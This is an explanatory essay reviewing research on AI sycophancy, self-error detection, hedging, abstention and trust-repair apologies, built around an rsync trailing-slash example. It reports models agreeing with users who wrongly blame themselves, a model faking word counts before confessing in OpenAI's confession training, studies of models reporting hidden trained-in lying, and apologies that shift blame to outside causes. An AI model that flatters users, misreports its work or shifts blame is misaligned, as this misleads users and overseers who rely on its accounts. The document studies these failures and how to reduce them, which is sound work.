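Sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with the user whether or not the user is right, can produce either failure. A sycophantic assistant told "you got the slash wrong" will apologise even if its advice was correct. If the user instead says "I must have mistyped it", it will agree and overlook its own mistake. The second case may be common, since people who follow bad advice often blame themselves.

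Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025), in *Invisible Saboteurs*, studied how sycophancy affects people who are troubleshooting. They asked 24 undergraduates with basic knowledge of machine learning to fix two programs that made poor predictions. Each program had four planted errors, such as failing to shuffle the data. Participants wrote down what they thought was wrong, then had 10 to 15 minutes to improve the program with a chatbot's help.

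Each participant used a sycophantic chatbot for one program and a less sycophantic one for the other, in varying order. Both ran on GPT-4.1. A separate model with access to the solutions identified the user's misconceptions and passed them to the chatbot. The researchers told the sycophantic chatbot to support what the user believed. The other chatbot had no such instruction and usually corrected the misconceptions.

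They scored each program from 0% (no improvement) to 100% (every planted error fixed). The average was 4.8% with the sycophantic chatbot and 49.3% with the other. Results varied widely between people, but the difference was statistically significant (p = .003). The 49.3% probably overstates how well people would do with an ordinary assistant, which isn't told what the user has misunderstood.

Seventeen of the 24 participants (71%) did not notice the sycophancy, and participants rated the two chatbots about equally helpful and reliable. Some who did notice a difference attributed it to their own prompting. One thought they had done worse because they had asked the sycophantic chatbot irrelevant or uninformed questions. That may explain this person's result but not the overall one, because participants' questions contained misconceptions about equally often with both chatbots.

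The sycophantic chatbot did harm mainly by leaving false beliefs in place. Neither chatbot significantly changed people's confidence in correct beliefs. In the rsync story, the assistant did a different kind of harm by contradicting a user who was right. A sycophantic assistant might well have left the slash alone and become a problem only when the user started to blame themselves.

### What may have changed in newer models

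Newer models have surpassed all the ones tested in these experiments, so the percentages reported should not serve as estimates for a current assistant. The work on missed errors used models such as Llama 3.3 and Claude Sonnet 4, the study of changed answers used Gemma 3 and GPT-4o, the brainteaser experiments used o3 and DeepSeek models, and the debugging study used GPT-4.1.

Models' tendency to miss their own errors has probably weakened most, because reasoning models already did better at the time. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, gpt-oss-20B flagged 77% of the false statements without any change of label, and DeepSeek-R1 flagged all of them in a small additional test. Reasoning does not fully fix the problem, though, since Qwen3-30B flagged only 53% with its reasoning switched on.

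There is less reason to expect false confession to fade in the same way. Han and colleagues tested reasoning models too, and every model accepted the swapped labels in most cases.

### Presenting the advice as someone else's

One remedy is to have the model review its advice without knowing where it came from. *Cross-Context Review* proposes using a separate session, so that the model receives the work as outside material. In the rsync example, the software could open a new session, supply the two commands and have the model explain what each one does with the photographs.

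Somebody still has to decide what to review. Chen and colleagues knew which statement was false because they had planted it, and they regard finding the error as a separate, unsolved problem. Troubleshooting conversations are often short enough for the software to submit all of the assistant's instructions for review.

The wording of the review also matters. Gemma's confidence was closest to ideal when it saw neither its own answer nor anyone else's opinion, so the review should probably include what the user observed, such as the nested folder, but not whom they blame. It also should not present the advice as authoritative. When Chen and colleagues told Qwen2.5-72B to treat a memory entry as true without checking it, the model adopted the entry's false statement 70% of the time, up from 3%.

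Starting a fresh session doesn't give a model knowledge it lacks. This is a serious limit, because the models Tsui tested caught few of their natural errors when the errors appeared to be someone else's.

### Training models to report their own failings

Developers can also train a model to admit its errors. *Spilling the Beans* (2025) used 770 short conversations in which a model answers a factual question and the user then asks whether the answer was true. Each factual question appears twice, once with a right answer and once with a wrong one. If the model learned from wrong answers alone, it could score perfectly by always confessing, but with this balance it would be wrong half the time.

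OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a more elaborate method, tested on a version of GPT-5 Thinking. After its main answer, the model writes a confession that lists what the answer should have done and whether it did. Training rewards the confession only for honesty, and nothing in it affects the reward for the answer. In one example, the model had to write a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. It put false word counts after the sentences, then admitted in the confession that it had not met the requirement.

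In tests that OpenAI designed to provoke bad behaviour, the model broke its instructions and failed to confess in an average of 4.4% of cases. OpenAI's wording implies that this is a share of all cases, including those where the model followed its instructions. If the model broke its instructions in half the cases, for example, it would have failed to confess in 8.8% of that half.

Almost all the missed confessions happened because the instructions were ambiguous or the model had not detected its mistake. The wrong slash rule was an undetected mistake, so the assistant had nothing to report, whereas a model that fakes a word count has evidence of what it did. Confession training should therefore help more with shortcuts and disobeyed instructions than with honest errors in technical advice.

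Training does not seem to have made false confessions much more common. In *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI researchers compared a newer version of the method before and after training. The model became more likely to admit bad behaviour when it had occurred, and its reports changed little when nothing had gone wrong. Results on one test got worse, mostly because of borderline cases where the model admitted giving wrong answers but not why it gave them. The researchers also warn that a model may confess honestly only to what someone thought to ask about.

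*Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) looked at habits instead of single answers, testing whether models could describe behaviour they had picked up in training. In a setting where the training examples contained obvious lies, one method produced accurate general reports, such as "I give false information", in 420 of 500 responses, while another produced none. A developer could learn from such a report that an assistant is unreliable, but an rsync user still wouldn't know which instruction was wrong.

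OpenAI's confessions are also separate from the answer, and the model writes one only when a system message requests it. Unless the software shows the user the relevant part of the confession, they will see the confident answer and won't know that the model reported a problem with it.

### Checking against the manual or the computer

Outside evidence can correct both failures, because it does not depend on who wrote the advice or who is complaining about it. Chen and colleagues note that when earlier research did get models to correct themselves, the signal usually came from outside, such as from a tool or running a program.

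The rsync manual would show the assistant that its correction was wrong. If a different user insists that a correct command was at fault, the same manual gives the assistant a reason not to admit fault. Running both commands on test folders can do the same in either case.

The assistant can still misread the result or consult the manual for the wrong version. It can also read the manual correctly, restore the slash and say nothing about having removed it. Designers should therefore have the assistant compare each result with the specific claim it made earlier and tell the user if the claim was wrong.

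## Signalling doubt before the user acts

An assistant that checks the manual only after a command fails can't warn the user before they run it. It could have expressed doubt in the message that removed the slash. If it had written "I'm not certain that the trailing slash is optional", the user might still have run the shortened command. But when the photographs arrived one folder too deep, the user would have had reason to suspect the missing slash and not just their own typing.

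The Bayes' rule calculation for the assistant's own fault also applies to the user's beliefs. A trusting user might put the chance of bad advice at 1%, and the chances of a slip and a system fault at 5% each. If the copy then fails, the user should put the probability that bad advice caused it at 9%, and that a slip did at 45%. If a warning had raised the initial 1% to 20%, those probabilities would be 67% and 17%.

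Those numbers are invented. Researchers have mostly measured whether people follow advice that comes with a warning and how sure they feel afterwards. They have less often studied whom people blame when such advice fails, so the effect on blame is an inference.

### "I'm not sure, but..."

A hedge is a phrase that expresses doubt. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, tested two kinds with 404 people, split into four groups. Each person answered eight yes-or-no medical questions and could search the web. Three groups also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which was right on half of the questions. One of these three groups saw no hedges. For the other two, the researchers hedged a random half of the answers, using the first person for one group ("I'm not sure, but it seems...") and general terms for the other ("There is uncertainty, but it seems...").

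| Group | Final answers that matched the AI's | Right answers |
|---|---|---|
| AI without hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| AI with first-person hedges | 74.8% | 72.8% |
| AI with general hedges | 77.6% | 67.9% |
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% |

First-person hedges significantly improved accuracy, while general hedges did not. However, accuracy did not differ significantly between the two hedged groups, so this is limited evidence that first-person wording works better.

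In an exploratory analysis of the questions the AI got wrong, people who saw no hedges answered 33.0% correctly. The first-person group answered 52.0% correctly when the AI hedged and 43.6% when it didn't. Since that group did better than people who saw no hedges even when the AI didn't hedge, the hedges may have made people warier of the AI in general. The hedges also made people less willing to use it (2.91 on a five-point scale, against 3.25 without hedges).

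When the AI was right, a general hedge lowered accuracy from 94.8% to 83.1%, and a first-person hedge lowered it from 92.2% to 89.2%.

People's explanations for why the AI hedged matter most for blame. With first-person hedges, 20.7% attributed the hedging to the AI's own limitations, compared with 7.4% with general hedges. People who saw general hedges more often cited conflicting information or a hard question (51.5% against 41.3%). Users who think the assistant lacks the ability to answer have a reason to suspect it later, while those who think the task is hard may conclude that they weren't capable of it themselves. A few participants thought the AI hedged to escape responsibility, which would be a fair suspicion of an assistant that hedged everything.

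### Confident wording in other languages

Small changes in wording can have a large effect on how often people rely on an answer. In the 2024 paper *Relying on the Unreliable*, people relied on an answer 4% of the time when it began with "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% with "I'm pretty sure it's", 84% with "I'm pretty confident it's" and 96% with "I am certain it's". Few designers would expect such a large gap between "pretty sure" and "pretty confident".

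Leaving out any expression of confidence also affects how much users rely on an answer. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, cite earlier research in which people relied on plain statements even more than on emphatically confident ones. The rsync assistant's plain statement that the slash makes no difference may therefore have been as persuasive as a guarantee.

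Rathi and colleagues had three models answer 7,494 multiple-choice questions in each of five languages and indicate their confidence in each answer. GPT-4o, the most accurate of the three, was wrong in 11% of its strongly worded answers in English, 15% in German and Japanese, 16% in French and 18% in Mandarin.

The researchers recruited bilingual speakers of English and either French, German or Japanese, 45 for each language pair. Participants saw hard geography questions with the beginning of an AI's reply, such as "I think it's...", and chose whether to rely on the reply or look up the answer. They relied on strongly worded replies 66% of the time in English and 79% in Japanese.

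GPT-4o hedged far more in Japanese than in English, but hedges are common in ordinary Japanese, and the same people were more willing to rely on a hedged reply in Japanese than in English. An assistant that translates its English warnings word for word could therefore give a weaker warning in Japanese. Rathi and colleagues estimated the risk of relying on a confident wrong answer from GPT-4o by multiplying the error rate by the reliance rate, and got 7.5% in English and 11.7% in Japanese. The error and reliance rates come from different sets of questions, so the comparison between languages is more useful than the percentages.

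### Doubt about the whole answer

A warning about an assistant's answer can also make users doubt themselves. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, gave 192 people eight medical questions with AI answers, half of which were wrong. One group saw no sign of uncertainty. The others saw uncertainty shown as a bar with one number for the whole answer, a diagram with a number for each reasoning step, or red shading on individual words.

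| Uncertainty shown for | Agreed with the AI | Confidence in the AI's answer (1–5) | Confidence in own final answer (1–5) | Right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.4% | 3.58 | 4.25 | 65.7% |
| The whole answer | 65.7% | 3.50 | 4.09 | 61.7% |
| Each reasoning step | 66.9% | 3.44 | 3.96 | 64.6% |
| Individual words | 73.0% | 3.62 | 4.16 | 64.8% |

Doubt about the whole answer significantly lowered people's confidence in their own final answers but not their confidence in the AI's. It also didn't help them tell good answers from bad ones. Their confidence was about 0.2 points lower than the first group's whether the AI was right (4.29 against 4.48) or wrong (3.88 against 4.08). The 2024 experiment on hedges similarly found that people were less confident in their own final answers to questions where the AI hedged.

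This doesn't prove that people's self-doubt was misplaced, because many gave the AI's answer as their final answer and had good reason to be less sure of it after a warning. The researchers also didn't record what people believed beforehand. Still, a vague hedge could easily add to self-doubt. "This might not work" doesn't identify what might go wrong, so a user who already expects to make mistakes can take it to mean that they will make one.

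Showing doubt in more detail, for each reasoning step, lowered people's self-confidence further, and they also checked less. They clicked links on 31.8% of questions, compared with 55.7% in the group that saw no uncertainty, and searched the web on 24.7%, compared with 34.2%. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that people treated the diagram as a way of checking. If so, an assistant that points to a doubtful step should also give the user a way to settle the doubt.

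Shading individual words to show how likely the model had been to choose them raised agreement with the AI without making people more accurate. The researchers think the shading reassured people about particular parts of the text, perhaps because the unshaded words looked safe. A word's probability is also a poor guide to whether a claim is true. A model might give "optional" a low probability only because "unnecessary" would have worked just as well.

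The bar, diagram and shading looked very different, so some of these effects may come from the displays' design rather than their level of detail.

### Whether a model's hedges mean anything

A hedge can help only if the model is more likely to be wrong when it hedges. In *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, Liu and Cohan (2026) tested a weaker requirement, that a model consistently use each uncertainty phrase for the same level of confidence. Their tests covered 13 models and 11 sets of questions.

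They estimated a model's confidence by asking it the same question several more times. If a model writes "the slash is probably optional" and 3 of 10 further answers contradict this, its confidence in the sentence is 1 − 3/10 = 0.7. The average over all sentences containing "probably" is the confidence the model attaches to that word.

Liu and Cohan then used these averages to predict a model's confidence in new sentences. The predictions were off by 8 to 16 percentage points on average for questions from the same set, and by 12 to 29 points for questions from other sets. The same phrase may therefore express a different level of confidence in a science quiz than in a conversation about backups.

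For most of the models the researchers reported, the main signal was whether the model hedged at all, and the difference between "probably" and "possibly" carried much less information. Most models seemed to rank phrases in a similar order from one set to another, but the rankings included the absence of a hedge as one of the phrases. For Qwen3-32B, leaving it out reduced the correlation between rankings from 0.88 to 0.27, where 1 means an identical order.

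This method measures consistency, not correctness. A model that learned the slash rule wrongly may make the same mistake every time and so appear fully confident.

Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, used earlier research to find the probabilities that people attach to 115 hedging phrases. They then worked out which probabilities would best predict whether GPT-4o's answers to a set of science questions were right when it used the same phrases.

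| Phrase | What people take it to mean | Best fit for GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| "almost certain" | 92% | 68% |
| "very likely" | 85% | 36% |
| "likely" | 66% | 0% |
| "I think" | 63% | 71% |

Users would reasonably take "very likely" as a stronger assurance than "I think", but from GPT-4o it was a weaker sign that the answer was correct. The exact figures are somewhat suspect because the researchers fitted them to a few hundred questions per set, and it is hard to believe that every answer GPT-4o called "likely" was wrong. GPT-4o is also an old model.

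A developer who has a record of an assistant's past answers and whether each was right can still use the method. The developer can estimate how likely an answer is to be right when the assistant uses a given phrase, and have the software replace misleading phrases before users see them. Duan and colleagues found that these estimates usually carried over fairly well, but not perfectly, from one model to another, so the record should come from that assistant.

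### How often models guess

Models can also differ in how readily they decline questions they can't answer correctly. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, measures this with a set of factual questions called AA-Omniscience. It reports a hallucination rate, which is the share of questions a model answered wrongly instead of declining, out of all those it failed to answer correctly.

The rate is the share of the questions a model fails to answer correctly on which it gives a wrong answer instead of declining, so a rate of 60% would not mean that 60% of its answers are wrong. Suppose two models each answer 600 of 1,000 questions correctly. The first has a rate of 60%, so it gives 240 wrong answers and declines 160 questions, and about 29% of the answers it gives are wrong. The second has a rate of 5%, so it gives 20 wrong answers and declines 380 questions, and about 3% of the answers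 it gives are wrong.

The rate doesn't penalize declining to answer, so a model that declined every question would score a perfect 0%. It also counts sincere mistakes as guesses.

### Declining to advise

Declining to give advice would have worked well in the rsync story, because the user's command was already correct. Researchers call this abstention. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) examines how it affects people's response to later advice.

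The study's 455 participants made eight financial decisions, each with two equally good options and some worse ones. Participants chose an option, saw the AI's advice and could then change their choice. In one group, the AI advised on every decision. The other group learned that the AI would advise only when its input was likely to help, and on two of the middle decisions the AI displayed "No advice available". The researchers counted how often participants switched to the AI's recommendation in the last two decisions, when both groups received advice.

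The effect of abstention varied with how people rated their own financial skill. Among the 115 who rated it highest, acceptance rose from 38.2% to 53.3%. Among the rest, acceptance fell from 73.4% to 68.1%, though that drop was not statistically significant. The difference between the two effects was significant (p = .016).

The researchers' explanation is that confident people get tired of weighing advice against their own judgement, so a quieter assistant wears them out less. The AI's behaviour in the comparison group may also have contributed. Where the other group's AI abstained, the comparison group's AI recommended a different good option whatever the person had chosen, so it told some people who had already chosen well to switch. These needless corrections would annoy anyone who knew the subject.

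Removing the slash was unnecessary and wrong. An assistant that left working commands alone would avoid such mistakes, and experienced users might be more receptive to the advice it did give. But every recommendation in the experiment was sound. If holding back makes experts more receptive to advice in general, it could also make them more receptive to bad advice.

Wolczynski and colleagues chose at random when the AI would abstain and gave no reason for any abstention. A real assistant can do better by stating what it doesn't know. This matters most for beginners, who may have no command of their own to fall back on.

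### Asking a question first

An assistant can also ask for missing information before it answers. People like this, but it can make them less careful. In *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), 180 people used an assistant for three everyday decisions, such as choosing a smart lock. The assistant asked half of them two clarifying questions first. Two of the three recommendations each broke one of the task's stated requirements, such as installation within a week.

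People who had answered the assistant's questions felt better understood and more satisfied. They spent less time reviewing the recommendations, made fewer follow-up requests and accepted more recommendations unchanged, including faulty ones. They were especially likely to miss errors in the part of the decision that a question had covered. For example, someone who had told the assistant whether they would install the lock themselves might overlook that the recommended installation date was too late.

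The same could easily happen with rsync. The assistant might ask, "Do you want the photographs directly in `/backup/photos`, or in a folder inside it?" The user answers "directly", and the assistant, still mistaken about what the slash does, removes it. The user now has more reason to trust the command because the assistant asked about this point.

Zheng and colleagues studied questions about preferences, which cannot correct an assistant's false belief about how software works. A question about the user's experience might. Before correcting a command, the assistant could ask, "Has this command put the files in the right place before?" so that the user can give evidence against the correction. The assistant should ask without suggesting that the command looks wrong, because a nervous user may otherwise withdraw a correct command before answering.

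### Giving the user something to check

Sources are the best-studied way to help users check a claim. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people difficult factual questions with answers from a fictional AI called Theta. The researchers varied whether the answers were right and whether Theta included an explanation, links to sources or both. The table shows how often people submitted Theta's answer as their own.

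| Theta's reply | When Theta was right | When Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| With sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| With an explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| With both | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Sources made people more likely to accept right answers and less likely to accept wrong ones. Explanations made them more likely to accept both. The researchers had picked questions that most people got wrong in a pilot, which is probably why, without sources or explanations, wrong answers seemed more plausible than right ones.

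The links would have helped more if more people had opened them, but 189 of the 308 never clicked on any. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a source got the answer right 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had sources but opened none. People chose whether to click, so opening the sources may not account for the whole difference.

Visible contradictions also make people less likely to accept a wrong answer. In one reply, Theta wrote that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People accepted 69.7% of wrong answers with contradictory explanations and 83.3% of those with consistent ones. Only three replies contained contradictions, and the researchers had not planted them, so differences between the questions may have contributed to the gap. Even so, an assistant that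 quotes the manual beside its own claim gives the user a chance to notice a conflict.

A check that the user can run is more direct than a link. For rsync, the assistant could suggest `rsync -avn photos /backup/photos`, which lists the files that rsync would transfer without copying them. If their names begin with `photos/`, the real command will create the extra folder. The assistant should explain this in advance, because a user who doesn't know what a bad result looks like may see the list and carry on.

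This approach has only indirect support, since Kim and colleagues tested links, not commands. Many users would presumably skip a check, as many skipped the links, but they would still see that the assistant considered its own edit a possible cause of trouble.

### Wording the rsync instruction

An assistant can easily express doubt about the wrong thing. In "Paths in rsync are tricky, so this may not work", the doubt is about the task. In "This should work if you typed the path correctly", it is about the user, who becomes the obvious suspect if the copy fails. In the versions below, the doubt is about the assistant's claim about the slash.

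| Choice | What the assistant could write | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Hedge | "I think you can drop the slash, but I may have that rule wrong." | The user has no way to settle the doubt |
| Decline | "I don't know whether the slash matters, so I've left your command as it is." | It gives no help to someone without a command |
| Ask | "I'm not sure whether the slash matters. Has this command worked for you before?" | The user may not know |
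| Name a check | "I removed the slash, but I may be wrong about it. Run `rsync -avn photos /backup/photos` first. If the file names begin with `photos/`, put the slash back." | It takes an extra step |

If the assistant can't consult the manual, it should usually name a check if there is a quick and safe one. It should decline if the user's version may already be right and it has no evidence against it. If only the user has the missing information, the assistant can ask for it. If nobody can easily test the claim, it can fall back on a hedge alone. Any of the four also makes it easier for the assistant to bring up its own advice if the step later fails.

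All this depends on the assistant detecting a possible problem, but the one in the rsync story was confident. Designers can address this by attaching a check to certain kinds of step, however confident the model is. Good candidates are commands that can delete files, menu paths that depend on the software version, and any change to something the user wrote. The last of these would have covered the edit to the slash in the user's command. The list should be short, because people in the 2024 experiment became less willing to use an AI that hedged half of its answers in the first person.

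## Telling the user about a likely fault after a step fails

An assistant that attached a check to its edit can refer back to that check when the copy goes wrong. The confident assistant in the rsync story gave no warning, so it has to say for the first time that its advice may be at fault, just as the user may be starting to suspect that they mistyped something. Its next message will influence whom the user blames and whether the next attempt works.

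Most of the relevant experiments are about trust repair, which is what a person or system says or does after an error to regain trust. Many compare apologies that attribute the failure to an internal cause ("I misunderstood your request") with apologies that attribute it to an external one ("The market behaved unusually"). The results conflict on which is better. Researchers have mostly judged apologies by how much trust they restored, but an apology can restore trust even if its explanation is wrong.

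### Experiments that favour taking the blame

In *Owning Mistakes Sincerely* (Mahmood, Fung and colleagues, 2022), 37 people tried five voice assistants in a simulated online shop. Each assistant misunderstood a word with two meanings, such as "bow" (for hair or for archery), and then corrected the order. Four of the assistants apologised, either seriously or casually, and blamed either themselves or others. The fifth, included for comparison, did not apologise.

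People thought the assistants that took the blame and apologised seriously were more intelligent, more likeable and better at recovering from errors than those that blamed others. They were also more willing to reuse an assistant that hadn't apologised than one that had apologised without accepting blame. However, the sample was small, and every order came out right in the end, so a false explanation had no consequences for anyone.

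*Evaluation of Failure Communication Strategies for Trust Repair in Human-AI Collaboration* (Klein, Wurm and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent experiment that is closer to troubleshooting, because participants followed a chat assistant's guidance to build LEGO cars by hand. People trusted the assistant significantly more when it told them about its mistakes than when it made no attempt to repair trust, and early repair tended to work better. This gives the rsync assistant a reason to mention the slash as soon as it suspects the slash is at fault, without waiting for the user to complain. But the main comparison was with silence, so the result supports speaking up more than it supports any particular wording.

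In an online experiment for the master's thesis *AI: "It's My Fault" or "It's Not My Fault"?*, Liao (2026) studied an AI that made an error on a team with humans and then apologised. Trust stayed higher when the AI blamed itself than when it blamed something else, but neither apology restored trust to its level before the error. After either apology, participants held the AI more responsible and its human teammates less responsible.

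That shift is encouraging for users who would otherwise blame themselves, though it comes from a constructed scenario and not from people's own failed tasks. Liao also found that when the AI had little power over the team's decisions, participants held it more responsible if it blamed something else than if it blamed itself. The pattern reversed when the AI had a lot of power. An assistant that only gives advice seems closer to the low-power case, since the user decides whether to run the command.

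### Experiments that favour an outside cause

In *How should intelligent agents apologize to restore trust?* (Kim and Song, 2021), 193 people played an investment game with advice from an AI agent. They made 40 investment choices over five rounds, during which the agent built up trust, damaged it and apologised. For some participants, the agent seemed human, with a human icon, and called itself "I". For others, it had a picture of a computer and called itself an algorithm.

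The apology either accepted full responsibility or accepted part of it and attributed the rest to an outside cause, such as an abnormality in the environment. Trust in the human-like agent recovered better when the agent took full responsibility, while trust in the machine-like agent recovered better when the agent also cited an outside cause. Mahmood and colleagues suggest this may be because people think a machine's abilities are fixed but expect a human-like agent to adapt. In Weiner's terms, a machine that admits its own limits has named a stable cause, so people expect the failure to happen again.

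Two experiments published in *AI & Society* in 2026 also favour apologies that give an outside cause. According to a summary by the consultancy OwnYourAI, *Apologizing artificial intelligence*, participants either estimated weights, which have a correct answer, or scored attractiveness, which doesn't. An AI or a human expert gave accurate estimates at first and then made an obvious error. Participants then saw no apology, a simple apology, or an apology with an explanation. In the explanations, the AI said either that the tool did not yet support certain features in the image (internal) or that the information fed into it had not included similar images (external).

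The researchers measured reliance as the weight people gave to the advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Someone who first guesses 60 kg, is advised 80 kg and settles on 70 kg has moved 10 of the 20 kg toward the advice, giving it a weight of 0.5. After an error and an apology, this weight fell by an average of 0.45 for the AI and 0.34 for the human expert. A simple apology from the AI did not significantly restore reliance. On the weight-estimation task, the external explanation restored reliance better than the internal one.

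These results conflict less with the others than they seem to. Current chatbots write "I" and hold a conversation, so Kim and Song's result for the human-like agent, which favours taking the blame, probably applies better to them. OwnYourAI likewise recommends external explanations only for AI that does not present itself as human-like, and only for objective tasks.

The outside causes also had nothing to do with the user. The AI blamed an unusual environment or missing images, so neither experiment supports asking whether the user mistyped the path. Missing images are arguably a defect in the product, though the researchers classed them as external. The equivalent for rsync would be "The documents I learned from did not explain the slash", which blames the user no more than "I was wrong about the slash" does.

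### Why restored trust is a poor guide

When an assistant is at fault for a failure, the user has good reason to trust it a little less. The weight-estimation result therefore doesn't justify having an assistant blame something external after every failure, even if doing so restores trust.

Laplace's rule of succession gives an idea of how much one wrong answer should lower the user's confidence in the next. It estimates the chance of success on the next try as (s + 1)/(n + 2), where s is the number of successes so far and n is the number of tries. If the assistant's first 19 answers were right, the estimate for the next one is 20/21, or about 95%. If the twentieth answer is wrong, the estimate drops to 20/22, or about 91%.

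The error therefore justifies a drop in trust of about four percentage points, from 95% to 91%. An apology that restored trust to 95% would persuade the user to ignore the error. If trust had instead fallen to 50%, an apology could usefully raise it, but only to 91%. Designers should aim for trust that matches how often the assistant is right.

If a loose cable caused the failure, the twentieth answer was correct and the user has no reason to trust the assistant less. The assistant should then say that the cable is loose, even if people would like it better for blaming itself, because this tells the user what to fix and protects the trust the assistant has earned. If the assistant's own advice caused the failure, blaming the cable would be shifting blame, but a trust score wouldn't show the difference.

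In the investment and estimation experiments, a false explanation could also score as well as a true one, because the researchers scripted both the error and the reason for it, and participants did not have to find and repair a fault afterwards. In ordinary troubleshooting, someone who is wrongly told that their backup disk is failing might buy a new one.

Aiming for trust could also encourage false confessions. Mahmood and colleagues cite research on human relationships in which even needless apologies increased trust, because they showed concern for the other person. An assistant trained to maximise trust might learn to apologise for correct commands.

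Useful corrections, on the other hand, may not earn any trust. In *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (2026), an AI assistant worked alongside a human adviser and visibly detected and corrected errors. People did not trust the AI correspondingly more, and they still held the human adviser mainly responsible. One possible reason is that the AI did not indicate how certain it was. A team that measured only trust might conclude that these corrections were worthless.

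The *AI & Society* researchers recognise that their advice has an ethical problem. According to OwnYourAI's summary, they suggest an AI might sometimes be allowed to blame outside factors for its own fault, for example when a navigation aid needs to keep its user calm in a high-stakes situation. But a navigation app can do this by giving the new route and explaining the fault later. In troubleshooting, the user needs the explanation immediately because it determines what they change next.

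### Apologies that explain, sympathise or only say sorry

*Who's Sorry Now* compared three styles of apology in a preregistered experiment with 162 people. The rote version was just "I'm sorry" followed by the correction. The empathic version focused on regret and the harm done, and the explanatory version described how the mistake happened.

Participants read conversations in which a fictional user, Alice, caught a chatbot making a mistake. The chatbot either suggested nursing or teaching when she had said she liked problem solving, cited an article that did not exist, or got the time of a reservation wrong. Participants then chose between two apologies. Both were followed by the same successful correction, so the choices reflected only the apology.

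People generally preferred explanatory apologies, but they favoured empathic ones for the stereotyped career advice and had no clear preference for the invented article. A misplaced backup is more like the wrong reservation time than the stereotyped advice, because it is a factual error that insults no one. The rsync assistant should therefore focus on explaining the error.

This test measured what people like, so it doesn't show that explanations helped anyone understand an error. Alice had already noticed the problem each time, and she was always satisfied in the end. The rsync user doesn't know what went wrong, so an explanation is probably more valuable to them than it was to her.

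Chatbots can make up explanations. *Chatbot apologies* (Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz, 2025) describes a conversation in which a user asked a chatbot why it could not provide links to its sources. The chatbot cited copyright and the risk of seeming to endorse the sources. When the user objected that these excuses made no sense, it replied that its training data did not include web addresses, that it had no insight into the reasons for the policy and that it should not have mentioned copyright.

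An assistant should therefore explain what was wrong with its instruction, as in "Without the slash, rsync copies the folder itself", which the user can look up in the manual. It should be wary of explaining why it gave the instruction, because an explanation like "My training data was out of date" is usually a guess.

### The objection that a chatbot cannot be sorry

Magnus and colleagues argue that chatbots cannot apologise at all. They draw on the philosopher Nick Smith's account of the most serious kind of apology, which has twelve typical features, including acknowledging the facts, accepting responsibility, committing to reform and feeling appropriate emotions such as sorrow or guilt. A recorded message apologising for a delay on the phone has few of these features. They say a chatbot's apology is wordier but no better, because no feeling lies behind it.

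Smith treats his list as an ideal, and a real apology can fall short of it. Magnus and colleagues therefore add two further arguments.

One argument from language is that apologising is an act, like an umpire's ruling, and requires the speaker to think of the wrong as their own as well as have the right information. A chatbot writes "I" because the word is common in its training text, but repeating other people's first-person words doesn't give it first-person beliefs.

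The other is about morality. People who accept an apology treat whoever apologized as someone who can decide to behave differently, but many chatbots keep nothing from a conversation after the user closes it. If a chatbot does better next time, it won't be because of a decision it expressed in its apology.

Chatbots also apologise without knowing whether they did anything wrong. One user told Microsoft's Copilot that an answer from a few days earlier had cost them $130. Copilot said it was really sorry before asking what the topic had been.

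Pretending that a chatbot's apology is real directs users only to the chatbot's imaginary feelings. Magnus and colleagues accept, for the sake of argument, that pretence works for factual statements. If a friend tells you to find Orion's belt and look up from there, neither of you has to believe in a hunter in the sky, because the pretence directs you to real stars. In the same way, treating a chatbot's output as a statement can direct you to facts about the world.

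This is a strong objection to elaborate apologies, but it does not count against a plain correction. "The slash matters, and I was wrong to remove it" is a claim about rsync and about the conversation. The manual can confirm the first half, and the second half follows from what the assistant wrote earlier. Neither depends on whether the assistant feels remorse. Magnus and colleagues allow that a better chatbot's apologies could be informative, for instance if it apologised more for serious mistakes and refused to apologise when it had made none.

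The word "I" could still suggest an agent that can make amends, but an alternative such as "the earlier instruction was wrong" is less clear about whose instruction it was. It seems better to keep "I" and drop claims the assistant can't support. An assistant that writes "I take full responsibility" can't replace lost photographs or pay for them, though the company behind it might. It also shouldn't promise never to repeat the error unless its software will store the correction. A brief "sorry" is a harmless courtesy when the assistant was wrong, as long as the useful information follows.

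### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask of their models

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) describes how the company's Claude models should behave, and some of its rules apply to mistakes. Businesses that build products on Claude can restrict what it does, but whatever they instruct, Claude should by default never deceive users in ways that could cause real harm or that users would object to. It should also ignore instructions to demean users in ways they would not want.

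A software company could therefore limit Claude to questions about its own products but, at least on a natural reading of these rules, could not tell Claude to blame customers' typing for Claude's errors.

The constitution also says that honesty matters so much for an AI because, as AIs become more capable, people need to be able to trust what they say "both about themselves and about the world" (quoted by thezvi in *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*). On this view, trust should come from honesty, so an assistant would be wrong to choose an explanation because it restores the most trust.

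The same honesty rules cover disagreement with users. hugobowne's *Claude's Constitution* summarises them as requiring Claude to be truthful, calibrated and free of "epistemic cowardice", which means avoiding a clear answer for fear of displeasing someone. Claude would break these rules if a user said "I must have mistyped the path" and Claude agreed, even though it could see in the conversation that the path was correct.

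OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) lists ways to reduce harm from the assistant's own errors, including expressing uncertainty and giving users the information they need to make their own decisions. An earlier version from February 2025 already had a rule against sycophancy, as *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* describes.

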